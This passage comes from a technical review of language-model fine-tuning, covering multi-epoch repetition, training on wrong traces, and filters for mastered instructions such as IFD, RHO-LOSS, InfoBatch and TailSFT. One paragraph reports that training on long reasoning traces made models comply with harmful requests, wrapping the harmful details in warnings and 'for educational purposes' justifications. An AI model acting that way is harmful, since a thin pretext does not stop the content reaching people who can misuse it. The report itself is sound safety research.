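Repetition may help because the model memorizes solutions it can reuse. If so, training on wrong solutions should hurt performance. Kopiczko and colleagues split traces from Qwen3-8B by whether the final answer was right, and trained Olmo3-7B separately on each set for 6,400 updates. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct traces. Their AIME 2025 scores were within a point of each other. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that wrong traces may come from harder problems, which could make them more useful.

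Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found similar results with several other models. Across five maths tests, models trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 when trained on correct traces. The runs lasted only three epochs, so this is weaker evidence about heavy repetition than Kopiczko and colleagues' result.

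These experiments suggest that models learn how to work through a problem more than they learn particular facts or answers. In a further test, Yu, Liang and colleagues trained only on problems that the base model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and the models still improved substantially on new problems. The base model had mastered the training problems if judged by its answers, but it may still have had a lot to learn from how the traces reached them.

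Yu, Liang and colleagues also varied the number of problems while keeping the total number of sampled solutions at about 64,000. This repeated problems with separately sampled solutions rather than repeating the same traces. Five hundred problems with 128 solutions each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four each, so repeating problems more often brought no benefit. The advantage that Kopiczko and colleagues found may therefore depend on training on exactly the same text again, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

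Repetition also helped when the teacher was weak. When Qwen3-0.6B generated the traces, Olmo3-7B's average accuracy at 6,400 updates rose from 2.2% with one epoch to 21.6% with 32. Additional data improved the best result only with the stronger teacher. With four times as many updates, the best result rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, but fell to 20.8% with Qwen3-0.6B.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining, but they describe the cause as an open problem. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, offer a different explanation that is about how networks learn and does not involve reasoning. They trained small networks on artificial tasks. In one, the input is 20 numbers that are each 1 or −1, and the network has to output the product of six of them without being told which six.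 The network solved this task in 1,500 steps when trained on about 16,000 examples. When trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs, it needed more than 2,000 steps, and each step took far more compute.

A small random sample has accidental imbalances, such as slightly more positive labels than negative ones. Liu, Goel and colleagues argue that repeated training on the sample reinforces these imbalances, which makes some layers grow faster than others and happens to speed up learning. Even a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speed-up. Setting the initial weights or the learning rate separately for each part of the network greatly reduced the advantage of small datasets.

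If the same thing happens in fine-tuning, training on fresh data with better learning rates might bring the same benefits as repetition. But these networks had two layers and started from random weights, whereas Olmo3-7B had already learned useful features in pretraining. The explanation is well supported for the artificial tasks, but it hasn't been tested on long reasoning traces.

### Why do short responses give different results?

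The validation losses in these results are consistent with those on ordinary instruction data. O'Neill and colleagues got lower loss from fresh examples than from repeated ones at the same number of updates, and Kopiczko and colleagues' losses are consistent with that. The results differ on how repetition affects the model's answers, and on the damage to instruction following that O'Neill and colleagues found.

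The length and difficulty of the responses probably explain part of it. Ruan and colleagues' models gained almost nothing on short maths solutions after three epochs. After four epochs on long traces, Olmo3-7B still failed to predict 16% of the tokens, so it had more left to learn. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of length by removing the exploratory reasoning from their traces, leaving only the final worked solution. After eight epochs, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 17.0% on AIME 2024 with the shortened responses and 66.0% with the full ones. The model learned more from the full traces, but Ren and colleagues compared repeated with fresh data only for those traces, so it is still untested whether repetition loses its advantage when the same responses are shorter.

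The starting model may matter more for instruction following. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for eight epochs on shortened solutions, and its IFEval accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.7%. O'Neill and colleagues saw their steepest decline, on customer support data, in a version of Qwen3-8B that could already follow instructions well. A base model has less of this ability to lose, but this is only a plausible explanation because the two studies used completely different training data. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained one instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on long traces, and it improved on tests of science, general reasoning and programming, but they did not vary the number of epochs.

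The quality of short responses also matters. When Ren and colleagues replaced the shortened solutions with human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval accuracy fell from 64.2% to 52.8%, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training for eight epochs on short responses can therefore help or harm the same base model, depending on who wrote the responses.

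The effect of batch size is harder to assess. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their Loopie models for about ten epochs in batches of at least 1,024 sequences and saw no overfitting. They report that conventional fine-tuning, with batches of 32 to 128, often starts to overfit between the second and fourth epochs. They hypothesize that averaging over so many examples keeps each update from specializing too narrowly. But they did not test batch size on its own, and each epoch covered about 200 billion tokens, which would be far harder to memorize than a typical fine-tuning set.

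In pretraining, batch size affects how much repetition a model can tolerate. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that with larger batches, training on repeated data worked nearly as well as training on fresh data for more epochs but for fewer updates. The evidence for fine-tuning is indirect. Repetition gave better results at a batch size of 1 in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments and at 32 in Ren and colleagues', so small batches alone cannot explain why repetition fails on other data.

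The learning rate complicates any comparison of epoch counts. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), a third epoch at a low rate improved science scores slightly and caused little extra forgetting, but did not match the best results from two epochs at a higher rate.

Studies of long traces mostly measure reasoning, but the same training can make models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and found that training on long traces made them comply much more often. The models tended to begin with a warning, write a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details. Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses after training on full traces, 31% after training on the shortened solutions, and 6% before training. Because the shortened solutions did less damage, the long reasoning itself seems to be a cause. Ren and colleagues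 did not test whether repeated traces do more damage than fresh ones.

The best model after fine-tuning may also be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, which often comes next. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which earlier checkpoints gave better results after reinforcement learning. Kopiczko and colleagues evaluated their models only after fine-tuning, so a developer who follows their stopping rule may train for too many epochs if reinforcement learning comes next.

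### How many epochs do developers use?

Published recipes tend to use more epochs for smaller datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues report that Olmo 3's developers trained for two epochs on more than two million examples, and that DeepSeek-R1's developers trained for two to three on a large curated set. They list five epochs for s1 and 15 for LIMO, two projects that taught models to reason with about a thousand carefully chosen examples or fewer. Developers usually report these numbers without comparing alternatives, so the numbers are weak evidence about what works best.

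Kopiczko and colleagues' results don't show that Olmo 3's developers should have used fewer examples and more epochs. Training for two passes over two million examples involves processing about four million, nearly 80 times as many as in the 51,200-update runs. In a run that long, a model would memorize 1,600 traces early on and could then keep learning only from new ones.

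## How can one tell before training that a model has mastered an instruction?

The most direct way to tell whether a model has mastered an instruction is to have the model answer it and then judge the answer. Measuring how much probability the model gives the reference response takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to generate any text. When developers use either method to filter out mastered instructions, they tend to also remove examples with poor reference responses or short answers.

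### Comparing the model's answer with the reference

IterSelectTune, the method of Song and colleagues, treats an instruction as easy if the base model's answer is better than the reference. Song and colleagues drew 15,000 examples from each of eight datasets, 120,000 in all, and used Llama 2 7B as the base model. The method works in rounds:

1. Group the instructions into 100 clusters and draw 100 from each, so that the sample covers many kinds of task.
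2. Pick 400 of these 10,000 instructions, at random in the first round and by score after that.
3. Have the base model answer them, and have GPT-4 score each answer and each reference from 1 to 10.
4. Label an instruction "easy" if the model's answer scores higher than the reference, and "hard" otherwise. A tie counts as hard.
5. Train BERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the instruction alone.

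The rounds end when BERT agrees with GPT-4 on more than 95% of the labels held out for checking. This took four rounds, so GPT-4 had to judge only 1,600 instructions. The score that ranks the remaining instructions is

$$Q(x) = 0.7\,M(x) + 0.3\,R(x)$$

M is BERT's estimate of the probability that instruction x is hard. R is the similarity between x and the closest instruction that GPT-4 has already labeled hard. For the final selection, the method draws a new clustered sample three times as large as needed and keeps the top third.

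| Training data | Average of eight benchmarks | MMLU | BBH | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 32.9 | 28.9 | 1.8 |
| Random 20% | 41.6 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 4.7 |
| Selected 20% | 46.2 | 45.5 | 33.8 | 5.2 |
| Selected 60% | 45.3 | 46.4 | 33.9 | 4.9 |
| All 120,000 examples | 44.1 | 46.5 | 34.1 | 4.8 |

Training on the selected 20% gave better overall results than training on the full dataset or the selected 60%, though the full dataset stayed slightly ahead on MMLU and BBH. A random 20% did worse than the full dataset, so the selection mattered. But much of the lead over the random 20% comes from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the model scored 78.7 with the selected data and 56.7 with the random data. Without RTE, that lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.0. The selected 20% also had a smaller lead over the full dataset with stronger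 base models, at 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and almost nothing for Llama 2 13B.

Removing mastered instructions can explain only part of this. In the first round, when instructions were chosen at random, GPT-4 labeled 62 of the 400 (15.5%) easy. If that share holds for the whole dataset, more than four-fifths of the examples the method left out were hard by its own definition. An accurate filter would also have removed all the easy instructions well before cutting the dataset to 60%, so the further gain between 60% and 20% must have another cause.

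There is also little evidence that BERT learned to recognize easy instructions. Its accuracy on held-out labels rose from 81% in the first round to 97% in the last, but the share of hard instructions among the 400 also rose over those rounds, from 84.5% to 95%. A classifier that always predicted "hard" would have been about as accurate.

The label itself has a more basic problem, because it depends on the reference as much as on the model. Here are four possible results of GPT-4's scoring:

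| Model's answer | Reference | Label | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Easy | The model has mastered the instruction |
| 3 | 2 | Easy | Both responses are bad |
| 9 | 9 | Hard | The model has mastered the instruction |
| 5 | 9 | Hard | The model has something to learn |

Leaving out the second example is sensible because its reference would teach the model to answer badly. But the model hasn't mastered that instruction, so IterSelectTune filters for quality as well as mastery. BERT never receives the reference, so it can detect quality only by learning which kinds of instruction tend to come with weak references. Song and colleagues did not test the two effects separately, and either could explain their results.

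### Scoring the model's answer alone

*MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) checks the quality of each example separately from whether the model has mastered it. It first uses a reward model to score every instruction with its reference answer, and drops the pairs that score below a threshold. One example asks for 2³ + 3² and gives the answer as 11 instead of 17. The reward model scores it at −3.09, so *MoDS* drops it before testing what the language model can do.

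They then choose a small, varied seed set from the remaining examples and fine-tune Llama 2 7B on it. This model answers every instruction that passed the quality filter, and the reward model scores the answers. Instructions with low-scoring answers count as necessary. Du and colleagues add a varied subset of these to the seed set and fine-tune the original model on the combined set.

The seed set matters because an untuned model may fail an instruction just by answering in the wrong form. After training on 1,000 examples, it may handle the same instruction well. Mastery can change just as quickly in the main training run, so some methods filter instructions during training rather than before it.

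On a mixture of 214,526 examples, Du and colleagues kept references that scored above 1 and counted an instruction as necessary if the model's answer scored below −1. The reference for a necessary instruction therefore scores more than two points higher than the model's answer. These thresholds rule out the two misleading cases in the table above, where both responses are bad or both are good.

With 1,000 seed examples and 3,000 necessary ones, the model beat one trained on the whole mixture, according to a language-model judge. It also beat a model trained on 4,000 varied examples that had passed the same quality filter but not the necessity test. Because the two sets were the same size and equally filtered for quality, this second comparison is among the better evidence that looking for what a model lacks is useful. Tests with fixed answers would make it more convincing.

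The necessity test depends on the accuracy of the reward model. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable across prompts. A correct one-word answer may score lower than a fluent but mediocre paragraph for another instruction. A fixed threshold could then select certain kinds of task instead of the tasks the model does badly. The method also has to generate an answer to every instruction that passes the quality filter, a step that IterSelectTune avoids by using BERT.

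### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Computing perplexity takes only a forward pass over the instruction and reference response, which by the earlier estimates is a third of the operations of a training step on the same text. A developer could then drop the examples with the lowest perplexity because the model already predicts them well.

Low perplexity can mean that the model has mastered the task, but it can also have other causes. The response may be trite, such as a stock refusal that the model has seen thousands of times. The instruction may contain most of the answer, as in a request to correct one spelling mistake in a paragraph. Or the model may have memorized the response in pretraining, and may recite it without being able to handle a similar instruction.

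Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) tries to correct for how predictable the response is in itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced it as the loss on a response given its instruction, divided by the loss on the response alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, use perplexities instead:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

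A low score means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A score of 1 or more means the instruction doesn't help at all. Both papers discard examples that score 1 or more as mismatched and keep those with the highest scores below 1.

Suppose one instruction asks for the plural of "The cat is drinking" and another asks for a short story about a lighthouse. With the first instruction, the loss per token on "The cats are drinking" is 0.18. Without it, the loss is 3.18, because nothing suggests a sentence about cats. The perplexities are 1.20 and 24.0, so the IFD is 0.05. The story has a loss of 2.20 with its instruction and 2.48 without, since most of its words could have been different either way. Its perplexities are 9.03 and 11.9, and its IFD is 0.76. The filter drops the plural and keeps the story. The table adds a stock refusal:

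| Response | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of perplexities | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence | 0.18 | 3.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Short story | 2.20 | 2.48 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Stock refusal | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The perplexity version of IFD ranks the trite refusal as the hardest of the three responses, while the loss version ranks it below the story. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the refusal, which has a perplexity of 1.30 on its own, has a perplexity-based IFD of at least 1/1.30, or 0.77, however well the model predicts it given the instruction.

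In the 2023 paper, IFD worked well on Alpaca. The researchers briefly trained LLaMA 7B on 1,000 varied examples, used it to score the whole dataset, and trained a new model on the 5% with the highest IFD. In a human comparison on 100 instructions, this model beat the one trained on all of Alpaca 49 times and lost 26 times. Models trained on random subsets or on the examples with the highest perplexity did worse than the one trained on the full dataset, and those trained on the examples with the lowest IFD did worst of all.

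The model had not necessarily mastered the low-IFD examples. The most common requests were to rewrite or edit a sentence among the 5% of Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, and to write a story or generate a list among the 5% with the highest. A model may be good at writing stories and still give any particular story a low probability. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high IFD as a sign of an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction. *CodeACT* (2024) notes that a low score may come from a simple task or from an instruction that contains detailed information about the answer.

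Several newer methods are meant to correct these signals. *D3* (2025) gives less weight to tokens where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, since many continuations may be valid there. Suppose a reference token has a probability of 0.05 in two contexts, one where the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens and one where it puts 0.95 on a single wrong token. The loss is 3.0 in both, but the *D3* score (with both of its constants set to 1) is higher for the confident mistake, at about 0.89 compared with 0.64. *T-SHIRT* (2025) computes IFD over selected tokens only, and includes an example that scores high on ordinary IFD but low on this version.

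*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* instead measures how much an example helps with others. It places the example in the prompt before a related instruction and records how far the related instruction's IFD falls. The examples that helped most were mostly not the hardest ones. On two datasets, the top tenth by this measure and the top tenth by IFD shared 10% and 14% of their examples, when chance alone would give 10%.

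Plain IFD is still in use. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) computes the loss version of IFD with Qwen3.5-4B and keeps the top tenth of the examples that score below 1, about 1.75 million. The brief first round of training uses only examples with middling perplexity, to avoid trivial and noisy ones.

### Sampling several answers

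When software can check an answer, as in mathematics or programming, the simplest test of mastery is to have the model try the problem several times and measure its pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. The pass rate doesn't depend on how the reference solution is worded, so a correct answer reached by a different method still counts.

A few attempts give a poor estimate of a model's success rate. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time gets four out of four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The table shows how often a model gets every attempt right at different true success rates.

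| True pass rate | 4 out of 4 | 8 out of 8 | 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

If half the problems in a dataset have a true success rate of 0.80 and the other half 0.99, a filter that drops every problem with four correct answers out of four will drop nearly all of the 0.99 problems. But about 30% of the problems it drops will be ones that the model still gets wrong one time in five. A looser rule makes more of these errors. In the experiment on already-solved problems described earlier, Yu, Liang and colleagues required seven correct attempts out of eight, and a problem with a true success rate of 0.80 passes that test half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 0.95, a developer would need 59 correct attempts in a row.

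Those attempts take a lot of compute. Generating eight answers of 500 tokens takes about 8,000N operations for a model with N parameters, while training on one such response takes about 3,000N per epoch. Stopping at the first wrong answer saves much of this compute on hard problems, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.20 needs only 1.25 attempts on average. Mastered problems still need nearly all eight, so most of the compute goes to examples the developer will discard.

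A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning or a lucky guess, especially on multiple-choice questions.

For instructions without a checkable answer, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* uses the variety of the model's answers. The model writes five answers at a high temperature, and the method turns each one into a vector of length 1. If v̄ is the average of the five vectors, their spread is

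$$D = 1 - \lVert \bar{v} \rVert^2$$

Five identical answers give a spread of 0. The final score combines the spread with a second measure of whether the answers differ in several ways or only along one direction. The method then selects the highest-scoring instructions from each of 1,000 clusters.

Llama 3 8B averaged 50.9 on six benchmarks when fine-tuned on the 10,000 highest-scoring examples from a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses. It averaged 46.1 with 10,000 random examples and 37.9 with the 10,000 lowest-scoring ones. This is what one would expect if consistent answers were a sign of mastery, but a model can also be consistently wrong, or give five different good answers to an open-ended request. With 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the method did no better than random selection.

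### Asking the model to rate the example

*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the model rate its own training data. The prompt contains an instruction, its reference answer and a request for a quality score from 1 to 5. The method reads the probability of each of the five digits as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It then multiplies the most likely digit by the average gap between that digit's probability and those of the other four.

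If the model gives a 5 a probability of 0.60 and the other digits 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the average gap is 0.50 and the score is 2.5. If it gives a 3 a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly, the gap is 0.875 and the score is 2.6, which ranks above the first example despite the lower rating. The method repeats this with five wordings of the prompt, lowers the score if the ratings disagree, and averages over Llama 2 models of three sizes, giving larger models more weight.

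Liu and colleagues put the cost of rating the 52,000 examples in the GPT-4 version of Alpaca with SelectIT at $27, compared with an estimated $2,872 for having GPT-4 rate them. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the top-rated 20% gave an average score of 36.2, compared with 34.1 for both the full dataset and a random 20%. Choosing the longest examples instead gave 35.5, and with the 13B model it matched SelectIT exactly. The examples SelectIT chose were longer than average and included more calculations, so its ratings may largely reflect length and type of task.

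SelectIT also does not measure mastery. The model rates the reference response, and it may well rate an excellent response highly even if it could have answered the instruction perfectly itself.

### What a wrong reference does to each signal

Errors in the references push these filters in different directions, so a noisy dataset can make one discard the examples that another keeps.

| Signal | Likely effect of a wrong reference |
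|---|---|
| IterSelectTune's comparison | The model's answer wins, so the instruction looks easy and the filter drops it |
| MoDS | The quality filter drops it before the necessity test |
| High perplexity | The response looks unfamiliar, so the filter keeps it |
| IFD | The instruction helps little, so the score is close to 1. The filter drops the example at 1 or above and favors it just below |
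| Pass rate | Correct answers fail the check, so the problem looks unsolved and the filter keeps it |
| SelectIT | The rating is low if the model notices the error, and the filter drops it |

A developer who wants to find mastered examples should therefore check the references before computing IFD. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) does this for Verilog, a language for designing circuits, by testing whether each solution works.

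### Which signal works best?

Few studies compare several signals on the same data and also test random selection. The table combines results from two that do. The first two columns come from *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* and are averages over three datasets. The other two come from Ivison and colleagues, who selected from a small pool and a large one. Every method chose 10,000 examples. Scores are comparable only within a column.

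| Signal | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B, pool of 200,000 | Llama 2 7B, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.2 | 63.9 | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 47.8 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| IFD computed by GPT-2 | 47.9 | 64.9 | – | – |
| SelectIT | 42.5 | 63.1 | – | – |
| Variety of answers | 49.2 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Middling perplexity | – | – | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Highest perplexity | – | – | 34.2 | 30.4 |

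Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity gave poor results, especially with the larger pool, which probably contained more garbled text. SelectIT did worse than random selection on all three datasets with both models, despite the good results in its own paper. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, SelectIT did almost as well as IFD, but that comparison did not include random selection.

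IFD beat random selection in one study and lost to it in the other, and the choice of tests probably explains most of the difference. Ivison and colleagues included two reading tests in which the answer is a short phrase from a passage, a kind of test on which IFD did poorly earlier in this report. With the smaller pool, IFD lost to random selection on both, but it led by an average of two points on the other five tests because of the judged chat test. A passage that contains the answer makes the response easy to predict, so IFD rates such examples as easy and leaves them out. The model is then trained on few short answers taken from a text.

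Some of the advantage over the full datasets may come from training less. The Llama 3 and Qwen models in the first two columns could already follow instructions, and with Qwen2.5-7B, even 10,000 random examples beat the full dataset all three times. In such cases, a filter can do well just because training on less data harms the model less.

The evidence mostly suggests that these signals don't measure what a particular model has mastered, because they work about as well when a different model computes them. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, can't carry out most of the instructions in these datasets. Yet *Superfiltering* found rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between its IFD scores and those of Llama 2 7B, and using GPT-2 made the filtering about 20 times faster. In the table, models trained on examples chosen with GPT-2's IFD scores did slightly better than models trained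 on examples chosen with their own. Selecting examples by the variety of a model's answers also worked across models. When Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each trained on examples the other had chosen this way, their average scores fell by less than a point.

Models of similar ability may have mastered much the same things, which could explain why Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 can select examples for each other, but not why GPT-2 succeeds. IFD, at least, seems to depend mainly on the text of the example, such as the kind of task and how closely the instruction determines the response. To find out what a particular model can already do, a developer has to look at that model's own answers.

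## How can mastered examples be detected and skipped during training?

A list of mastered examples goes out of date because the model masters more of its data with every epoch, as the rising token accuracy in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs showed, and may forget some examples while it trains on others. A developer can deal with both problems by checking the loss on each example during training and deciding each time whether to train on it. Most such methods judge mastery by the probability of the reference response, because generating and grading answers throughout a run would take too much compute.

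Developers can also use up-to-date losses to order the data instead of skipping any of it. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the examples from easy to hard in four ways, two of which depend on the current model. At each step, the method compares the next batch from each ordering and trains on the one with the lowest perplexity. With LLaMA, it did 7.0% better on average than two methods that fix the order in advance. This suggests that difficulty scores become outdated during training, although using four measures instead of one may also have helped. The result has little bearing on skipping mastered examples, because the method starts with what the model already predicts best.

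### Four rules on one batch

Suppose a batch partway through a run contains these five examples. The last column gives the loss of a second, smaller model trained only on held-out data.

| Example | Current loss per token | Loss of the held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Unit conversion | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Email summary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Database query | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Sum with a wrong reference answer | 2.60 | 2.50 |

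Write ℓ for an example's current loss and h for its loss under the held-out model. Four common rules treat the batch differently:

| Rule | Which examples to train on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Those with ℓ ≥ 0.10 | Skips the greeting |
| Lowest-loss share | All but the 40% with the lowest ℓ | Skips the greeting and the conversion |
| RHO-LOSS | The two with the highest ℓ − h | Trains on the query (0.90) and the summary (0.40) |
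| InfoBatch | All with ℓ at or above the mean, and a random half of the rest at double weight | Trains on the query and the wrong sum, plus a random selection of the other three |

A loss threshold of 0.10 stops training on a response once its average token has a probability of about 0.90. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, because a story may never reach that loss and a routine calculation may start below it. When Malladi and colleagues tried many settings of both rules on their graph task, the results were much more sensitive to the threshold than to the share of each batch dropped.

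Dropping a fixed share of the easiest examples in each batch adapts the cutoff to the run, but it drops that share whether or not the model has mastered those examples. Early in training, this skips examples that are only easier than the rest of the batch, and later it may keep many mastered examples.

Neither rule filters out bad data. The wrong sum's loss stays high, so both rules keep it in training, and its influence grows as they remove other examples. The lowest-loss rule raises its share of the batch from one in five examples to one in three.

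### RHO-LOSS

Mindermann and colleagues designed RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss, to separate material the model has not learned yet from material it cannot learn. They wanted to find the example that would most improve predictions on held-out data if the model trained on it. Trying every example would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives an equivalent quantity:

$$\log p(H \mid D, i) - \log p(H \mid D) = \ell_i(D) - \ell_i(D, H)$$

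D is the data the model has trained on so far, H is the held-out data and i is the candidate example. The left side is the drop in the loss on H from also training on i, and the right side is the drop in the loss on i from also training on H. So an example helps predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data helps predict the example.

The equation holds for ideal Bayesian learning, which neural networks only approximate. Mindermann and colleagues also replace the last term with the loss of a small model trained once on H alone, which gives the score ℓ − h. At each step, the method draws a large random batch, scores every example, and trains on the highest-scoring ones.

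A mastered example gets a low score because its current loss is already low. The wrong sum also gets a low score, because nothing in the held-out data makes a wrong answer predictable. Both of its losses are therefore high, and they differ by only 0.10. Selecting the two examples with the highest loss would have included the wrong sum. In controlled experiments, Mindermann and colleagues found that selecting by loss overwhelmingly picked examples with corrupted labels.

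RHO-LOSS was tested on five image datasets and two small language tasks, judging grammar and sentiment. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million web images of clothes with many wrong labels, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The model trained on held-out data needed only 62% accuracy to be useful, and one such model was reused for all the runs across five architectures.

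Reducing the number of training steps doesn't reduce compute in the same proportion. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a comparison of efficient training methods, lists three extra uses of compute: training the held-out model, running it once over the whole training set, and scoring the candidates for each batch. Scoring takes a forward pass, which uses about a third of the compute of a training step on the same text. If the method scores ten candidates for each one it trains on, a step uses 4.3 times as much compute as usual. Taking 18 times fewer steps would then reduce compute about fourfold, before counting the held-out model.

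All seven tasks were classification tasks, where a label is usually either right or wrong. Free-text responses are harder to predict even when they are good. A well-written story may have a loss of 2.2 under both models, which gives it a score near zero, so RHO-LOSS would skip it along with the noise. Selecting by instruction-following difficulty would favor the same story, so the two methods can make opposite selections for open-ended writing.

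### InfoBatch

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *InfoBatch*, wanted to save compute without changing what the model learns. Their method keeps the most recent loss of every example and compares it with the mean over the dataset. An example at or above the mean always stays in. An example below it drops out with probability r, and otherwise its loss gets a larger weight:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ \dfrac{1}{1-r} & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

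The expected weight is (1 − r) × 1/(1 − r) = 1, the same as in ordinary training. If the batch above were the whole dataset, the mean loss would be 1.05. With r = 0.5, the greeting, the conversion and the summary would each have a 50% chance of being dropped and would count double if kept. The summary is far from mastered, but the wrong sum raises the mean above the summary's loss. Without the wrong sum, the mean would be 0.66 and the summary would always be kept.

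InfoBatch doesn't change the expected gradient, so it should also do most of the harm that ordinary training does. If long training damages a model by pushing well-predicted tokens towards certainty, InfoBatch pushes them just as hard on average, while the other three rules push them less.

Skipping examples leaves fewer updates per epoch. With SGD, the larger weights also make up for this by increasing the gradients. Adam largely cancels such scaling, so with Adam the weights keep the examples in balance but do little to replace the missing updates.

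Using stored losses requires no extra forward passes, since training computes the losses anyway, but they can become outdated. When InfoBatch skips an example, it keeps the example's previous loss, even if the model has since forgotten the response. A rule that always skipped examples with low stored losses would never update those losses, so it would keep skipping examples the model had forgotten. Random dropping avoids this problem. With r = 0.5, the chance of skipping the same example three epochs in a row is one in eight. The other rules avoid it by computing a fresh loss whenever an example comes up. In a single-epoch run, however, each example comes up only once, so a skipped example is never reconsidered.

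InfoBatch trains on every example in the first epoch, when it has no losses to compare, so it saves nothing in a one-epoch run. In longer runs, it also trains on every example in the last eighth of the run. If 60% of the losses are below the mean, skipping half of those examples shortens an epoch by 30%. In an eight-epoch run, six epochs are shortened, for a total saving of 22.5%.

Qin and colleagues report that InfoBatch gave a 20% saving on instruction tuning with LLaMA, with no loss of performance. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, InfoBatch matched full training while skipping half of the examples, whereas choosing half in advance by a difficulty score lowered accuracy by 7.2%. This supports choosing during training which examples to skip, although the two methods also differ in whether they reweight the remaining examples.

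### TailSFT

Malladi and colleagues designed TailSFT to change what the model learns, so that it keeps more of its coverage. It works as follows:

1. Before training, compute the base model's average loss per token on every reference response.
2. At each step, draw a batch and compute the current loss on each response.
3. Subtract the starting loss from the current one, and drop the share γ of the batch with the most negative differences.
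4. Update the model on the remaining examples with the ordinary loss.

The share can stay fixed or rise during the run, for example from 0 to 0.5. With invented starting losses for the same five examples and γ = 0.4, TailSFT makes quite different choices from the lowest-loss rule:

| Example | Starting loss | Current loss | Change | TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 | Trains |
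| Unit conversion | 1.40 | 0.20 | −1.20 | Skips |
| Email summary | 1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 | Trains |
| Database query | 2.10 | 1.50 | −0.60 | Skips |
| Wrong sum | 2.70 | 2.60 | −0.10 | Trains |

TailSFT keeps the greeting, which the model had mastered before training began, and skips the query, which the model still predicts badly. This happens because TailSFT skips the examples that have improved most during fine-tuning, and these are not always the mastered ones. Ranking examples by their change in loss does help against forgetting. If other updates raise the greeting's loss to 0.30, its change becomes positive, and it becomes one of the last examples TailSFT would drop.

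#### Why compare with the starting loss?

Malladi and colleagues argue that a base model already contains useful information about how likely each good answer should be. Suppose it gives wrong answers a total probability of 0.50 and three correct answers 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ideal model removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions among the correct ones. Suppose also that the training data contains each correct answer once, and that training changes the base model as little as each rule allows.

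| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ideal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Standard SFT | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Stop once an answer reaches 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stop once an answer doubles its starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Standard SFT copies the frequencies in a tiny sample, and the fixed threshold pulls every answer to the same level. Only the relative rule recovers the ideal proportions. To generalize this, Malladi and colleagues measure the share of ideal answers that a model π makes at least N times too unlikely:

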